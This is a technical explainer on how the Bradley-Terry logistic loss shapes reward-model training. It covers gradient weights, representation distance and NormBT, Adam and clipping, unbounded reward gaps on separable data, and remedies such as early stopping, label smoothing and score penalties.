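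Elo's original version used the normal curve in place of the sigmoid. *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) shows that the familiar rule is then no longer a gradient step, because the true gradient contains an extra factor that depends on the rating difference. With that factor, the gradient weight is the height of the normal curve at Δ divided by the area to its left. It is 0.80 at a gap of 0, 2.4 at -2 and 6.2 at -6, and it goes on growing roughly in line with the size of the gap. (A unit of gap means more on the normal scale than on the logistic one, but rescaling would not stop the growth.)

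The gradient is limited by the shape of the logistic curve, not by maximum likelihood alone. The logistic curve has heavier tails than the normal curve in Thurstone's model, so it gives more probability to labels that contradict a large reward gap. Training a reward model with Thurstone's model instead would give badly misranked pairs far more influence, even though the two models usually fit similarly.

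### How much information a comparison carries

A heavy weight on upsets may look like a flaw, but the fit depends on it. Take the earlier case of a 73% preference for response A over response B, which a gap of 1 fits. Each label for A pushes the gap up with a weight of 0.27, and each label for B pushes it down with a weight of 0.73. On average the pushes cancel:

0.73 × 0.27 - 0.27 × 0.73 = 0

At a gap of 1, the larger weight on the minority labels exactly offsets their smaller number. The majority's total push would be stronger at any smaller gap, and the minority's would be stronger at any larger one.

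Individual labels still scatter around this average. Writing p for the probability that A wins, the push is 1 - p with probability p and -p with probability 1 - p. Its variance is

p(1 - p)² + (1 - p)p² = p(1 - p)

This quantity is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely one comparison determines the gap. It equals the curvature σ(Δ)σ(-Δ) from the first table. With n independent comparisons of the same two responses, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(n p(1 - p)).

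Comparisons between evenly matched responses are the most informative about reward scale. Estimating a gap with a standard error of 0.2 takes 100 comparisons if the true gap is 0, about 240 if it is 2, about 1,400 if it is 4 and about 10,000 if it is 6. Larger gaps need more comparisons because the weaker response rarely wins. It wins about once in 400 comparisons at a gap of 6 and about once in 3,000 at a gap of 8. A few hundred comparisons cannot reliably distinguish these two gaps. In 100 comparisons at a gap of 6, there is a 78% chance that the weaker response never wins.

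Theoretical guarantees about preference probabilities give weaker guarantees about the reward gap when the gap is large. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions, a neural-network reward model's predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones as the amount of data grows. Dividing a small error in the probability by p(1 - p) gives the approximate error in the gap. An error of 0.001 in the probability therefore corresponds to an error of 0.004 in the gap between evenly matched responses, but about 0.4 when the gap is 6.

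Lopsided pairs, in which one response is much better than the other, are an easy way to teach the model which response is better. Before the model has learned to tell the two apart, its reward gap is near 0, so the gradient weight is near 1/2, and the label is almost always correct. To teach the model the scale of the rewards, which matters in reinforcement learning, annotators have to compare responses of similar quality, even though they will disagree about them more often.

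### Training without the weight

Rafailov and colleagues wrote the DPO gradient for a pair as the product of β, the weight σ(-Δ), and a direction that raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. They argued that the weight matters because a "naïve version" of the method without it can cause the language model to degenerate.

The DPO paper includes a baseline called unlikelihood, which raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's, with a coefficient α between 0 and 1 on the lowering. At α = 1, its gradient is the DPO gradient with a constant in place of σ(-Δ). The paper reports tests with α values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 on its simplest task, in which GPT-2-large had to continue film reviews in a positive tone and a sentiment classifier supplied the preferences. DPO achieved the best trade-off on this task between reward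 and drift from the starting model.

The team left unlikelihood out of the summarization and dialogue comparisons because it generally produced meaningless text, which they attributed to the unconstrained lowering of the rejected responses' probability. For the harder task of summarizing Reddit posts, the evidence is two sample outputs, both consisting almost entirely of the word "when".

Replacing the weight σ(-Δ) in the DPO gradient with a constant corresponds to using the loss -Δ. This loss has no minimum, so training can lower the rejected response's log-probability indefinitely. The reference probabilities enter the gradient only through σ(-Δ), so a constant weight also removes the reference model from training, and nothing then keeps the language model close to its starting point.

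The experiment is a weak test of the sigmoid weight in particular. Its two samples show that a constant weight can fail badly, but not that the sigmoid is the best replacement. Rafailov and colleagues did not try the hinge loss, which also stops widening a pair's gap once it is large enough. The experiment also doesn't test the limit at the negative end, because a constant weight of 1 is almost identical to σ(-Δ) for confidently wrong pairs. With equal coefficients on both responses, the damage must come mainly from pairs that the model already ranks correctly, where the constant weight stays at 1 but σ(-Δ) would have shrunk toward 0.

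## From the reward gap to the model's parameters

Training cannot set a reward gap directly. It changes the network's parameters, and the gap moves as a result. With θ standing for the parameters, the full gradient from the previous section is

∇θ L = -σ(-Δ) × ∇θ Δ

The loss limits the gradient weight but not the gradient of the gap, ∇θ Δ, which measures how much the gap changes when each parameter changes slightly. This gradient depends on the network and the two responses, so two pairs with the same gap can have very different effects on the model.

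### The score layer

The effect is easiest to see in the last layer, where the gap is w · (h_chosen - h_rejected), so

∇w Δ = h_chosen - h_rejected

The length of this vector is the representation distance, d, so the size of the loss gradient for the score layer is exactly σ(-Δ) × d.

Two pairs with a gap of 0 both have a gradient weight of 0.5, but their gradients differ in size if their representation distances d differ. If d is 0.2 for the close pair and 4 for the far pair, the gradients have sizes 0.1 and 2, a twentyfold difference. A gradient step on one pair with learning rate η adds 0.5η(h_chosen - h_rejected) to w, which raises that pair's gap by 0.5ηd². The close pair's gap therefore rises by 0.02η and the far pair's by 8η, or 400 times as much.

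Distance also limits the size of the gap, which can be at most d times the length of w. If w has length 1, the close pair's gap must lie between -0.2 and 0.2, so its gradient stays between 0.09 and 0.11 whether or not the model ranks the pair correctly. The far pair's gradient falls to 0.11 only when its gap reaches 3.6, where the model already gives the label a probability of 97%.

### The rest of the network

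The layers below the score layer produce the vectors h, and training changes them too. Xie and colleagues extend the analysis to these layers with an extra assumption. Let J_chosen and J_rejected be the matrices of derivatives of the two vectors with respect to the lower layers' parameters. The assumption is that these matrices differ by at most a constant L_g times the representation distance. The full gradient then satisfies

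‖∇θ L‖ ≤ σ(-Δ) × k × d, where k = √(1 + (L_g‖w‖)²)

This is only an upper bound. The score layer alone contributes σ(-Δ) × d, so the true size lies between that and k times that, a wide range if k is large. The assumption is also fairly strong, because two different texts can reach similar final vectors by different routes through the network, and a change in the lower layers might then move the two vectors differently.

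The measurements are more convincing than the bound. Xie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between the size of the gap's full gradient and the representation distance in gemma-2b-it, a small Google model. In Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the correlation rose from 0.68 at the start of reward-model training to 0.93 after some training. They also sorted preference pairs into bins with nearly equal gaps and found that, within each bin, pairs with larger distances had larger gradients.

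The effect varies by subject. RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, groups its pairs into Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning. The Reasoning pairs had the smallest gradients on average and the smallest representation distances. In one of them, the task is to write a Go program that finds a number's largest prime factor. The two answers are identical except that the correct one checks whether the candidate factor j is prime, while the wrong one checks the original number n. In a typical Safety pair, by contrast, one response refuses a harmful request and the other answers it, so they share little text.

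DPO has no score layer, so a correction based on final-layer distance does not carry over to it directly.

### Dividing by the distance

Xie and colleagues propose NormBT, which multiplies each pair's loss by μ/d, where d is the distance between the two responses' vectors and μ is a running average of d. A tiny constant added to d prevents division by zero. Dividing by the size of the reward gap's full gradient would be more exact, but it would require extra backward passes through the network, whereas d is available as soon as the model has scored the two responses. Training treats the multiplier as a constant, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by moving the two vectors apart.

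If the close and far pairs make up the whole batch and μ equals their mean distance of 2.1, the multipliers are 10.5 and 0.525, and both score-layer gradients have size 1.05. NormBT also changes the limit on the gradient with respect to a pair's reward gap from 1 under the plain loss to μ/d, which is 10.5 for the close pair, but no pair's score-layer gradient can exceed μ.

The researchers trained both language models as reward models on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each. The table gives the percentage of RewardBench pairs the models ranked correctly, first averaged over the four categories and then for Reasoning alone.

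| Base model and data | Average, plain loss | Average, NormBT | Reasoning, plain loss | Reasoning, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b-it, Unified-Feedback | 72.25 | 73.57 | 75.41 | 80.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Unified-Feedback | 75.24 | 76.96 | 71.70 | 76.93 |
| gemma-2b-it, Skywork | 78.63 | 80.12 | 77.46 | 80.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 80.31 | 81.48 | 67.05 | 74.60 |

(The reported average of 75.24 looks like a mistake. The four category scores behind it average 74.70, which would make the improvement in that row larger.)

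Almost all of the gain comes from Reasoning. In a repeat with five random seeds and 40,000 pairs, Reasoning improved by 5.16 points (±2.13) and the average by 1.46 (±0.61). Reasoning makes up a quarter of the average, so it accounts for 1.29 of the 1.46 points. Some other categories got slightly worse. In the first row of the table, Chat-Hard fell from 40.35 to 39.80. In the last row, Chat fell from 86.03 to 83.80 and Safety from 89.86 to 88.78. One might expect these last two drops from a method that gives far pairs less weight.

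NormBT also did better in other tests. On RewardBench pairs where the plain and NormBT models disagreed, NormBT's advantage was largest at small distances. It scored higher on three harder benchmarks, by 4.1 points on RewardBench-2, 1.1 on RM-Bench and 0.5 on Preference Proxy Evaluations. When the reward models picked the best of up to 402 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, a larger reward model gave higher scores to NormBT's picks. That larger model was not fully independent, because its developers had trained it on the full Unified-Feedback dataset.

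The method is sensitive to its details. Without the running average μ, the gemma model's average on Unified-Feedback fell to 67.78, well below its average with the plain loss. The average distance shifts considerably during training, so without μ the overall size of the updates shifts with it. Replacing the distance with cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the two vectors, gave 71.88.

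Xie and colleagues also tried existing techniques in the same setting. Gradient clipping, which shrinks unusually large updates, gave an average of 72.69 and a Reasoning score of 77.96. Its gain on Reasoning was nearly half of NormBT's, although results vary enough between seeds that a single run is weak evidence. Penalizing the size of the rewards left the average almost unchanged, at 72.23.

Label smoothing, which trains the model towards a probability of 0.9 instead of 1, lowered the average to 69.95 and Reasoning to 72.28. Smoothing subtracts 0.1 from the gradient weight, so the weight becomes negative once the gap passes 2.2. At a gap of 6, the plain weight is 0.002 and the smoothed one is about -0.098, a much stronger push in the opposite direction. The researchers' explanation, that smoothing weakens all gradients uniformly and so hurts close pairs most, is therefore incomplete. Distance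 does matter here too, since adding NormBT to label smoothing raised the average to 73.46.

### When a small distance means a doubtful label

The case for NormBT depends on the assumption that close pairs should have more influence. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a small distance can have two causes. The responses may differ in one decisive detail that the model has not learned to detect, as in the Go example. Or they may be near-duplicates that no annotator could reliably tell apart, in which case the plain loss's weak update is useful because it limits the effect of an almost random label.

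Representation distance cannot distinguish these cases, because it measures how differently the network encodes two texts, not how much better one is. Two good poems in different styles may be far apart even though annotators split evenly between them. The two Go programs are close, although any competent programmer would prefer the same one. In the worked example, NormBT multiplies the close pair's gradient by 10.5 whether its label is certain, arbitrary or wrong.

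The datasets in these experiments suited NormBT. Most of the pairs came from human annotation or careful curation, and the researchers removed pairs whose responses had identical ratings. They warn that NormBT could amplify noise in data with many near-duplicates, and they did not test it with deliberately reversed labels. Its gains on Reasoning are good evidence that the plain loss undertrains some informative close pairs, but not that close pairs should get more weight in every dataset.

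### What Adam does to a fading gradient

Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a learning rate, so its steps shrink as the gradient fades. Reward models often train with a different optimizer. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, the documentation for the reward trainer in its TRL library, listed AdamW as the default in 2025. AdamW is a variant of Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed to adjust the step size separately for each parameter. For every parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and takes the step

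change in parameter = -α × m / (√v + ε)

α is the learning rate and ε is a stability constant, usually 10^-8 and unrelated to the label flip rate. Suppose that every gap grows from 0 to 6, so that every gradient weight falls from 0.5 to 0.0025, and the rest of the gradient stays the same. Both m and √v eventually become 200 times smaller, so the step returns to its old size. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) explains more generally that the size of a gradient-descent update scales with the learning rate times the gradient, while the size of an Adam update scales with the learning rate alone.

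In a model whose only parameter is the gap, gradient descent with very small steps needs learning rates that add up to about 408 to move the gap from 0 to 6. With steps of constant size α, where α is the learning rate, they need to add up to only 6. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, studied linear classifiers that can fit all their labels. They proved that with the logistic loss and ε set to 0, Adam's training loss eventually falls at least exponentially in the sum of the learning rates, even as the gradient shrinks.

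The stability constant ε eventually makes Adam's steps fade again. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) shows that once the gradients are much smaller than ε, the denominator is nearly constant and the steps become proportional to the gradient. In the one-parameter model, the gradient equals ε at a gap of about 18. A large network could reach ε at a smaller gap because its gradient is spread over many parameters. If the gradient of the gap had length 1 and were spread evenly over two billion parameters, each component of the loss gradient would fall to 10^-8 at a gap of about 7.7.

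Real training runs may be too short for Adam to offset much of the fading. With the default settings, √v takes about 1,400 steps to halve after the gradients disappear, but one pass through 80,000 pairs in batches of 256, the setup that Xie and colleagues used, takes only 313 steps. Over such a short run, v is close to a plain average of all the squared gradients so far. If the gradients became 200 times smaller halfway through, Adam's last step would be about 0.7% of its original size, compared with 0.5% for gradient descent. Adam does compensate fully for gradients that are small from the start.

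Conflicting labels shrink Adam's steps for a different reason. Opposite gradients cancel in m, but their squares add up in v, so the ratio m/√v falls. Kingma and Ba call this ratio the signal-to-noise ratio and consider the smaller steps desirable because the gradient's direction is then uncertain. Adam therefore tends to preserve small gradients that agree and damp those that conflict.

Adam can change the relative influence of pairs, but it does not equalise them, because it divides each parameter's total gradient rather than each pair's contribution. Suppose the far pair's two vectors differ only in the first coordinate, by 4, and the close pair's differ only in the second, by 0.2. If the model trains on both pairs together, gradient descent raises the far pair's gap 400 times as much as the close pair's. Adam's first step changes both components of w by α, so the gaps rise by 4α and 0.2α,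 a ratio of 20. If both pairs instead differ in the same coordinate and direction, their gradients add up before Adam divides, and the far pair supplies 95% of the sum.

The proofs for full-batch Adam do not cover small batches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) shows that when a linear classifier is trained on one example per step, Adam can reach a different solution from full-batch Adam. The per-sample version follows a path closer to gradient descent with a separate learning rate for each parameter. Shrinking every gradient equally still leaves the steps unchanged, but their direction depends on the batches.

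Xie and colleagues obtained the NormBT results using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, not Adam. Adam might already remove part of the imbalance that NormBT corrects, so their experiments cannot show how much of the improvement would remain with Adam.

### Clipping a batch and bounding a pair

TRL's default settings also clip the gradient to a length of 1. This sounds like the limit that the logistic loss puts on each pair, but it applies to the whole batch. If g is the batch's average gradient and c is the threshold, batch clipping replaces g with

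min(1, c/‖g‖) × g

When clipping shrinks the batch's average gradient, it shrinks every pair's contribution by the same factor, so the pairs' relative influence stays the same. Per-pair clipping limits the size of each pair's gradient before averaging.

In the worked example, the gradients have lengths 0.1 and 2. If they are perpendicular and the clipping threshold is 0.5, the average gradient has a length of about 1, so batch clipping halves both contributions and the far pair still has 20 times the influence of the close pair. Per-pair clipping leaves the close pair's gradient at 0.1 and cuts the far pair's to 0.5, which reduces the ratio to 5. Unlike NormBT, per-pair clipping doesn't amplify the close pair.

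With Adam, batch clipping may have even less effect. If it shrinks every batch's gradient by the same factor, that factor cancels in m/√v. Clipping then matters mainly when some batches have much larger gradients than others.

Nobile and Grohs (2026), in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, compared the two kinds of clipping on AlexNet, an image classifier, with 100 classes of pictures. Test accuracy was 57.96% without clipping, 58.84% with batch clipping and 64.64% with per-sample clipping. Batch clipping affected only about 0.13% of the gradients at the chosen threshold, but other thresholds did no better. They suggest that a few examples with very large gradients were responsible. Per-sample clipping made training about 1.3 times slower, and on the language model GPT-2 the extra time outweighed the benefit.

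The experiment shows that the two methods can behave very differently, but it did not use reward models or deliberately wrong labels. A per-pair limit also does not guarantee protection against label noise. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) cites earlier work in which clipping the parameter gradient alone did not effectively counteract wrong labels.

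## Why reward gaps keep growing when the labels never conflict

When the model confidently ranks a pair correctly, the pair's gradient weight σ(-Δ) is close to zero. The weight is still positive at every finite gap Δ, so each further step widens the gap a little. On separable data, where some setting of the model ranks every training pair in agreement with its label, the gaps keep growing for as long as training continues.

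For a linear score w · h, the loss has no minimum at any finite w if some weights w* rank every pair correctly. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove this in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. Moving w in the direction of w* raises all the gaps, which lowers every pair's loss. The loss approaches zero only as the gaps go to infinity.

### How fast a single gap grows

Suppose that the gap is the only parameter and gradient descent takes very small steps. Let t be the sum of the learning rates so far. Then

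dΔ/dt = σ(-Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^Δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^Δ and integrating from Δ = 0 at t = 0 gives

Δ + e^Δ = t + 1

| Training time t | Gap Δ | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |

After the first few units of time, the weight is close to 1/t and the gap is close to log t. Training ten times longer adds about 2.3 to the gap, however long training has already lasted. The gap is the running total of past weights, which has no upper limit when the weights shrink like 1/t. It would level off if they shrank like 1/t². With the hinge loss, the gap would stop growing at exactly 1.

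### When repeated comparisons have a finite best fit

If response A beats response B in 9 of 10 comparisons, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of log 9, or about 2.2. Widening the gap further would raise the loss on the one contrary label by more than it lowers the loss on the other nine. If A wins all 10, widening the gap always lowers the loss, so no finite gap minimizes it.

For more than two items, Lester Ford published the exact condition for a finite best fit in 1957. However the items are divided into two groups, each group must win at least one comparison against the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this using a diagram with an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser. A finite best fit exists exactly when one can follow the arrows from any item to any other. *Generalized Results for the Existence and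 Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that it is not enough for the comparisons to link all the items together, and credits Zermelo with proving the same condition in 1929.

Bradley's taste test met the condition, since even the weakest variant won some comparisons against each of the others. The condition can also fail for only some of the items. Suppose A and B each win five of their ten comparisons with each other, and both always beat C. The best-fitting gap between A and B is 0, but C's score falls without limit. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe the result as estimated probabilities of 0 or 1.

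The labels for a pair can all agree even when the population is divided, and they always agree when only one annotator labels the pair. If 73% of annotators prefer A to B, five annotators will all make the same choice about 21% of the time, and ten will do so about 4% of the time.

### Why language-model data usually fail the condition

Annotators compare most responses only once, so the losing response never has a win. Ranking several responses does not prevent this kind of one-sided record, because the top response never loses. If a model could score every response independently, the best fit would therefore have an infinite reward gap for almost every prompt. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) draws this conclusion for the common case of two recorded responses per prompt.

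A reward model relies on features shared across prompts, so labels from different prompts can conflict. If annotators prefer the longer answer for one question and the shorter answer for another, a model that detects only length cannot fit both labels. A more flexible model can remove the conflict by finding another feature that separates the two cases.

If the difference vectors h_chosen - h_rejected are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others, some weight vector w in the score layer gives every pair a gap of exactly 1. A score layer with 4,000 inputs can therefore fit any labels on 4,000 such pairs, even labels chosen by coin toss. Training the rest of the network adds billions of adjustable parameters, while the datasets in the previous section had 80,000 pairs. The main exception to separability is a dataset that contains the same pair of responses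 with both labels, which no model can fit. Separability mainly shows where training is heading, because short runs usually end long before the model has fitted every label.

### The direction of the growing weights

As the weights of a linear model grow, their direction settles down. Soudry and colleagues proved that on separable data, for any starting point and any small enough step size, gradient descent on the logistic loss gives

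w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here t counts the steps, and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every pair a gap of at least 1. Its direction is called the maximum-margin direction because, among all weight vectors of the same length, ŵ makes the smallest gap as large as possible.

The fading gradient produces this result. Once all the gaps are large, a pair whose gap is 5 above the smallest has less than 1% of the weight of the pair with the smallest gap, so nearly all of the gradient comes from the pairs with the smallest gaps.

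The close pair and the far pair from the previous section, whose representation distances are 0.2 and 4, show how slow this is. Suppose their difference vectors are perpendicular, the hidden vectors stay fixed and w starts at zero. Each gap then follows the one-pair formula with t multiplied by the squared distance.

| Training time t | Far pair's gap | Close pair's gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
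| 1 | 2.7 | 0.02 | 130 |
| 100 | 7.4 | 1.3 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.6 | 10.6 | 1.6 |

In the maximum-margin direction the two gaps are equal. The 400-fold difference in speed eventually leaves the far pair's gap larger by a constant of about 6, which matters less as both gaps grow. Plain training therefore corrects the imbalance that NormBT addresses, at least in this simple model, but only after far more training than a reward model receives. In general, the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks like 1/log t, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) finds the same direction and the same slow rate for constant step sizes larger than the original proof allows.

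It is less clear how much of this carries over to deep networks. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to networks of any depth whose layers are all linear. For a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, Soudry and colleagues could prove it only when training changes a single layer, the loss goes to zero and the units eventually stop switching on and off. In their experiments, Adam converged to a different direction. None of these theorems determines which direction a reward model will take when all its layers train together.

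The growth in scale appears in practice. Soudry's team trained an image classifier for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data) with no penalty on large weights.

| Epoch | Length of last layer's weights | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

A logarithmic curve through the first and last lengths predicts 20.2 at epoch 400, very close to the actual value. The validation loss more than doubled even though the classifier made fewer mistakes. As the scores grow, the negative gaps on examples the model still gets wrong also grow in size, and the loss on each of those examples is roughly the size of its gap.

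A rising validation loss is therefore ambiguous for a reward model too, because the ranking may be getting worse or the scores may just be getting larger.

In reward models, the growth seems to happen below the score layer. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trained four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and found that the length of w stayed near its starting value of 1, while the distance between the representations of the chosen and rejected responses grew throughout the epoch, much more for some pairs than for others.

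### What larger gaps do to a language model

In reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of weight β, the ideal language model has a known form:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β)

If policy training reached its optimum, the odds between two responses would be their starting odds multiplied by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the gap between their rewards. With β = 1 and two responses that start out equally likely, a gap of 2.2 gives the better response 90% of their combined probability, a gap of 4.6 gives it 99%, and a gap of 6.9 gives it 99.9%. Training the reward model for longer widens the gap, which has a similar effect to lowering β. Hong and colleagues used β = 0.05, at which a gap of 1 already multiplies the odds by about 485 million. Actual training stops well short of the optimum, but it shifts the odds in the same direction.

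Shifting the scores to average 0, as Ouyang and colleagues did, leaves the gaps unchanged. Dividing all the scores by a constant would undo a uniform stretch, but it would not help when the gaps grow unevenly. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example in which option 1 has a true reward of 1, and options 2 and 3 have true rewards of 0. The data compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times but options 1 and 3 only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, option 3 has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison, so a win would not be a labelling mistake. If it wins, its best-fitting score is infinitely high, and a language model that maximises the fitted reward chooses option 3 every time.

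Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if people always prefer y to y', the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite reward gap. The formula above then gives y' a probability of zero for every value of β, so the penalty for drifting has no effect. The same can easily happen with limited data even when the true preference is weaker. If 80% of people prefer y, three independent labels will all favour it about half the time.

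"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" attributes the growing gaps to measuring rewards in log-odds. Raising a preference probability from 50% to 73% adds 1 to the reward gap, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. The paper's alternative, IPO, uses the preference probability as the reward, which cannot exceed 1. With two responses, a uniform starting model and a unanimous preference, IPO gives the preferred response a probability of σ(0.5/β), which is 62% at β = 1.

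One experiment trained DPO and IPO on three options with a single comparison of each pair, in which a beat b and c, and b beat c. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put practically all the probability on a for every β tested, whereas IPO stayed near the starting model when β was large.

The argument is about the minimum of the loss, which no finite run reaches. If the only parameter in DPO is m, the difference between the two log-probability ratios, then Δ = βm, and gradient descent gives Δ + e^Δ = β²t + 1 after time t. At t = 1,000, m is about 22 for β = 0.1 and about 11 for β = 0.5, so a larger β still keeps the language model closer to its starting point. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained with Adam, which largely removes the slowdown that limits m in a short run of gradient descent.

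They also suggest why a separate reward model may be safer than DPO. In practice, developers stop or regularize its training before the gaps become extreme, and this underfitting keeps the drift penalty effective. On this view, the gaps stay finite because of how developers train the model, not because of the loss.

### Stopping after about one epoch

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their reward model tended to overfit after a single epoch. Shuffling the pairs made this worse, because each of nine ranked responses could then take part in eight separate updates per epoch. Batching the pairs by prompt improved validation loss and accuracy, so the overfitting must have harmed the ranking of responses as well as the scale of the rewards.

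Zhu and colleagues explain why a short training run can work well. If all the scores start equal, one gradient step on the full dataset changes each option's score in proportion to its wins minus its losses. In their example, option 1 would have about 461 more wins than losses, while option 3 would have only 1 more, even if it won its single comparison in an upset. Option 1 gets the highest score because that single comparison has had little effect so far.

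That protection is temporary. With very small steps on the average loss, option 1's lead over option 2 is nearly correct by t = 10, but option 3 doesn't overtake option 1 until t is about 600. Any time between these two is a good time to stop. Real datasets contain pairs of every difficulty, so no single stopping time suits them all, and developers' choices vary. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), for instance, lists two epochs for its reward models, with a regularization coefficient of 0.001.

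### Softening the labels during training

Zhu and colleagues' own method, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels as training proceeds. Every label starts at 1 or 0. After each epoch, the method replaces a label y with a mixture of its old value and the model's prediction:

new y = (1 - β)y + βσ(Δ)

In this formula, β sets how fast the labels change and is unrelated to the drift penalty. With a label y between 0 and 1, the gradient weight is y - σ(Δ). Suppose a pair starts with a label of 1, and the model's predicted probability σ(Δ) is 0.6 after the first epoch. With β = 0.7, the value used in the language-model experiments, the label becomes 0.72, and the pair's weight falls from 0.40 to 0.12.

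For a pair whose labels all agree, this stops the growth. Zhu and colleagues describe the method with two differential equations, one for the gap and one for the label, and state that the only point of rest is a gap of 0 with a label of 1/2. That is not true when the labels are unanimous, since training then rests wherever the label equals the predicted probability. Solving the equations from their starting point gives a final gap that satisfies

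Δ(1 + e^Δ) = k

where k is the speed at which the pair's gap learns divided by the speed at which its label changes. The final gap is about 0.4 for k = 1, 1.6 for k = 10 and 3.4 for k = 100. Pairs that appear often in the data have a larger k and keep larger gaps, while a rare comparison such as the one between options 1 and 3 has little effect.

The test on language models used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true preferences. This model relabelled a public dataset of dialogues, and smaller reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters were trained on the new labels. They overfitted after one or two epochs with the plain loss, but with smoothing their test loss kept falling until it levelled off. A language model trained on the plain reward model's scores began to lose true reward within a few thousand steps, while one trained on the smoothed model's scores continued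 to improve.

The new labels followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so all their noise was of the kind the method's theory assumes. The researchers also restored the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch, because bad intermediate labels could otherwise damage the model. This step may explain some of the stability.

### Penalising large scores

Hong and colleagues add a penalty on the scores to the loss, called batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization. The printed formula is λ times the square of the average score in a batch. This cannot limit the gaps, because a pair with scores of +50 and -50 averages zero and incurs no penalty. The gradient they print is for a different penalty, proportional to the average of the squared scores, which pulls every large score towards zero. For one pair with freely adjustable scores, that penalty stops the gap Δ from growing once Δ(1 + e^Δ) = 2/λ, an equation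 of the same form as for data smoothing. The final gap is 5.8 for λ = 0.001 and 3.9 for λ = 0.01.

They trained reward models on 51,200 pairs labelled by another reward model, ArmoRM, and used Kendall's τ to measure how well the scores reproduced ArmoRM's rankings. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On new prompts answered by language models that had not contributed to the training data, the penalty raised τ from 0.587 to 0.611 for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 0.609 to 0.631 for a Llama model of the same size. For a Qwen model half as large, the gain was only 0.0007. A loss with extra terms that drive the scores further apart did worse than the plain loss for all four models, which supports the view that large scores hurt generalisation.

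Results were mixed on RM-Bench, a benchmark whose comparisons come in versions where style makes the better answer easy or hard to recognise. The table shows the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model with different penalties.

| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain loss) | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

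The penalty raised accuracy on hard comparisons and lowered it on easy ones, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. Hong and colleagues consider this a good trade because earlier work on the benchmark found that accuracy on hard comparisons best predicts how well a language model trained on the scores performs. Their own test modestly supports this. A small language model trained with the penalised reward model (λ = 0.001) won 9.02% of comparisons in AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for answer length, against 8.41% when trained with the unpenalised one. Its answers were also 39% shorter.

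*BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for images and text, tested a similar penalty on the squared sum of a pair's two scores, with coefficients up to 0.1, but left it out of the final recipe. This penalty is also zero whenever the two scores are equal and opposite, so it can centre the scores without limiting the gap between them.

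## What a wrong label does to the gradient and to the fit

Conflicting labels stop a reward gap from growing without limit. If a pair has many labels, its gap settles at the log-odds of the recorded choices. That value is right when annotators really disagree, but a mistaken label has exactly the same effect on the gap as a genuine minority preference.

### Disagreement, flips and content-dependent errors

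Researchers use "noise" for ordinary disagreement, random flips and errors that depend on the content of the responses. These three affect the fit differently.

The Bradley–Terry model already predicts disagreement, sometimes a lot of it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 labels from the model without adding any mistakes, and 33.6% of them favoured the response with the lower true reward. The frequency of such labels determines the scale of the fitted scores. If annotators become less consistent and choose as though every reward gap were half as large, a response that used to win 90% of its comparisons wins 75%, an example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). The fitted gap falls from 2.2 to 1.1, which correctly describes how these annotators choose.

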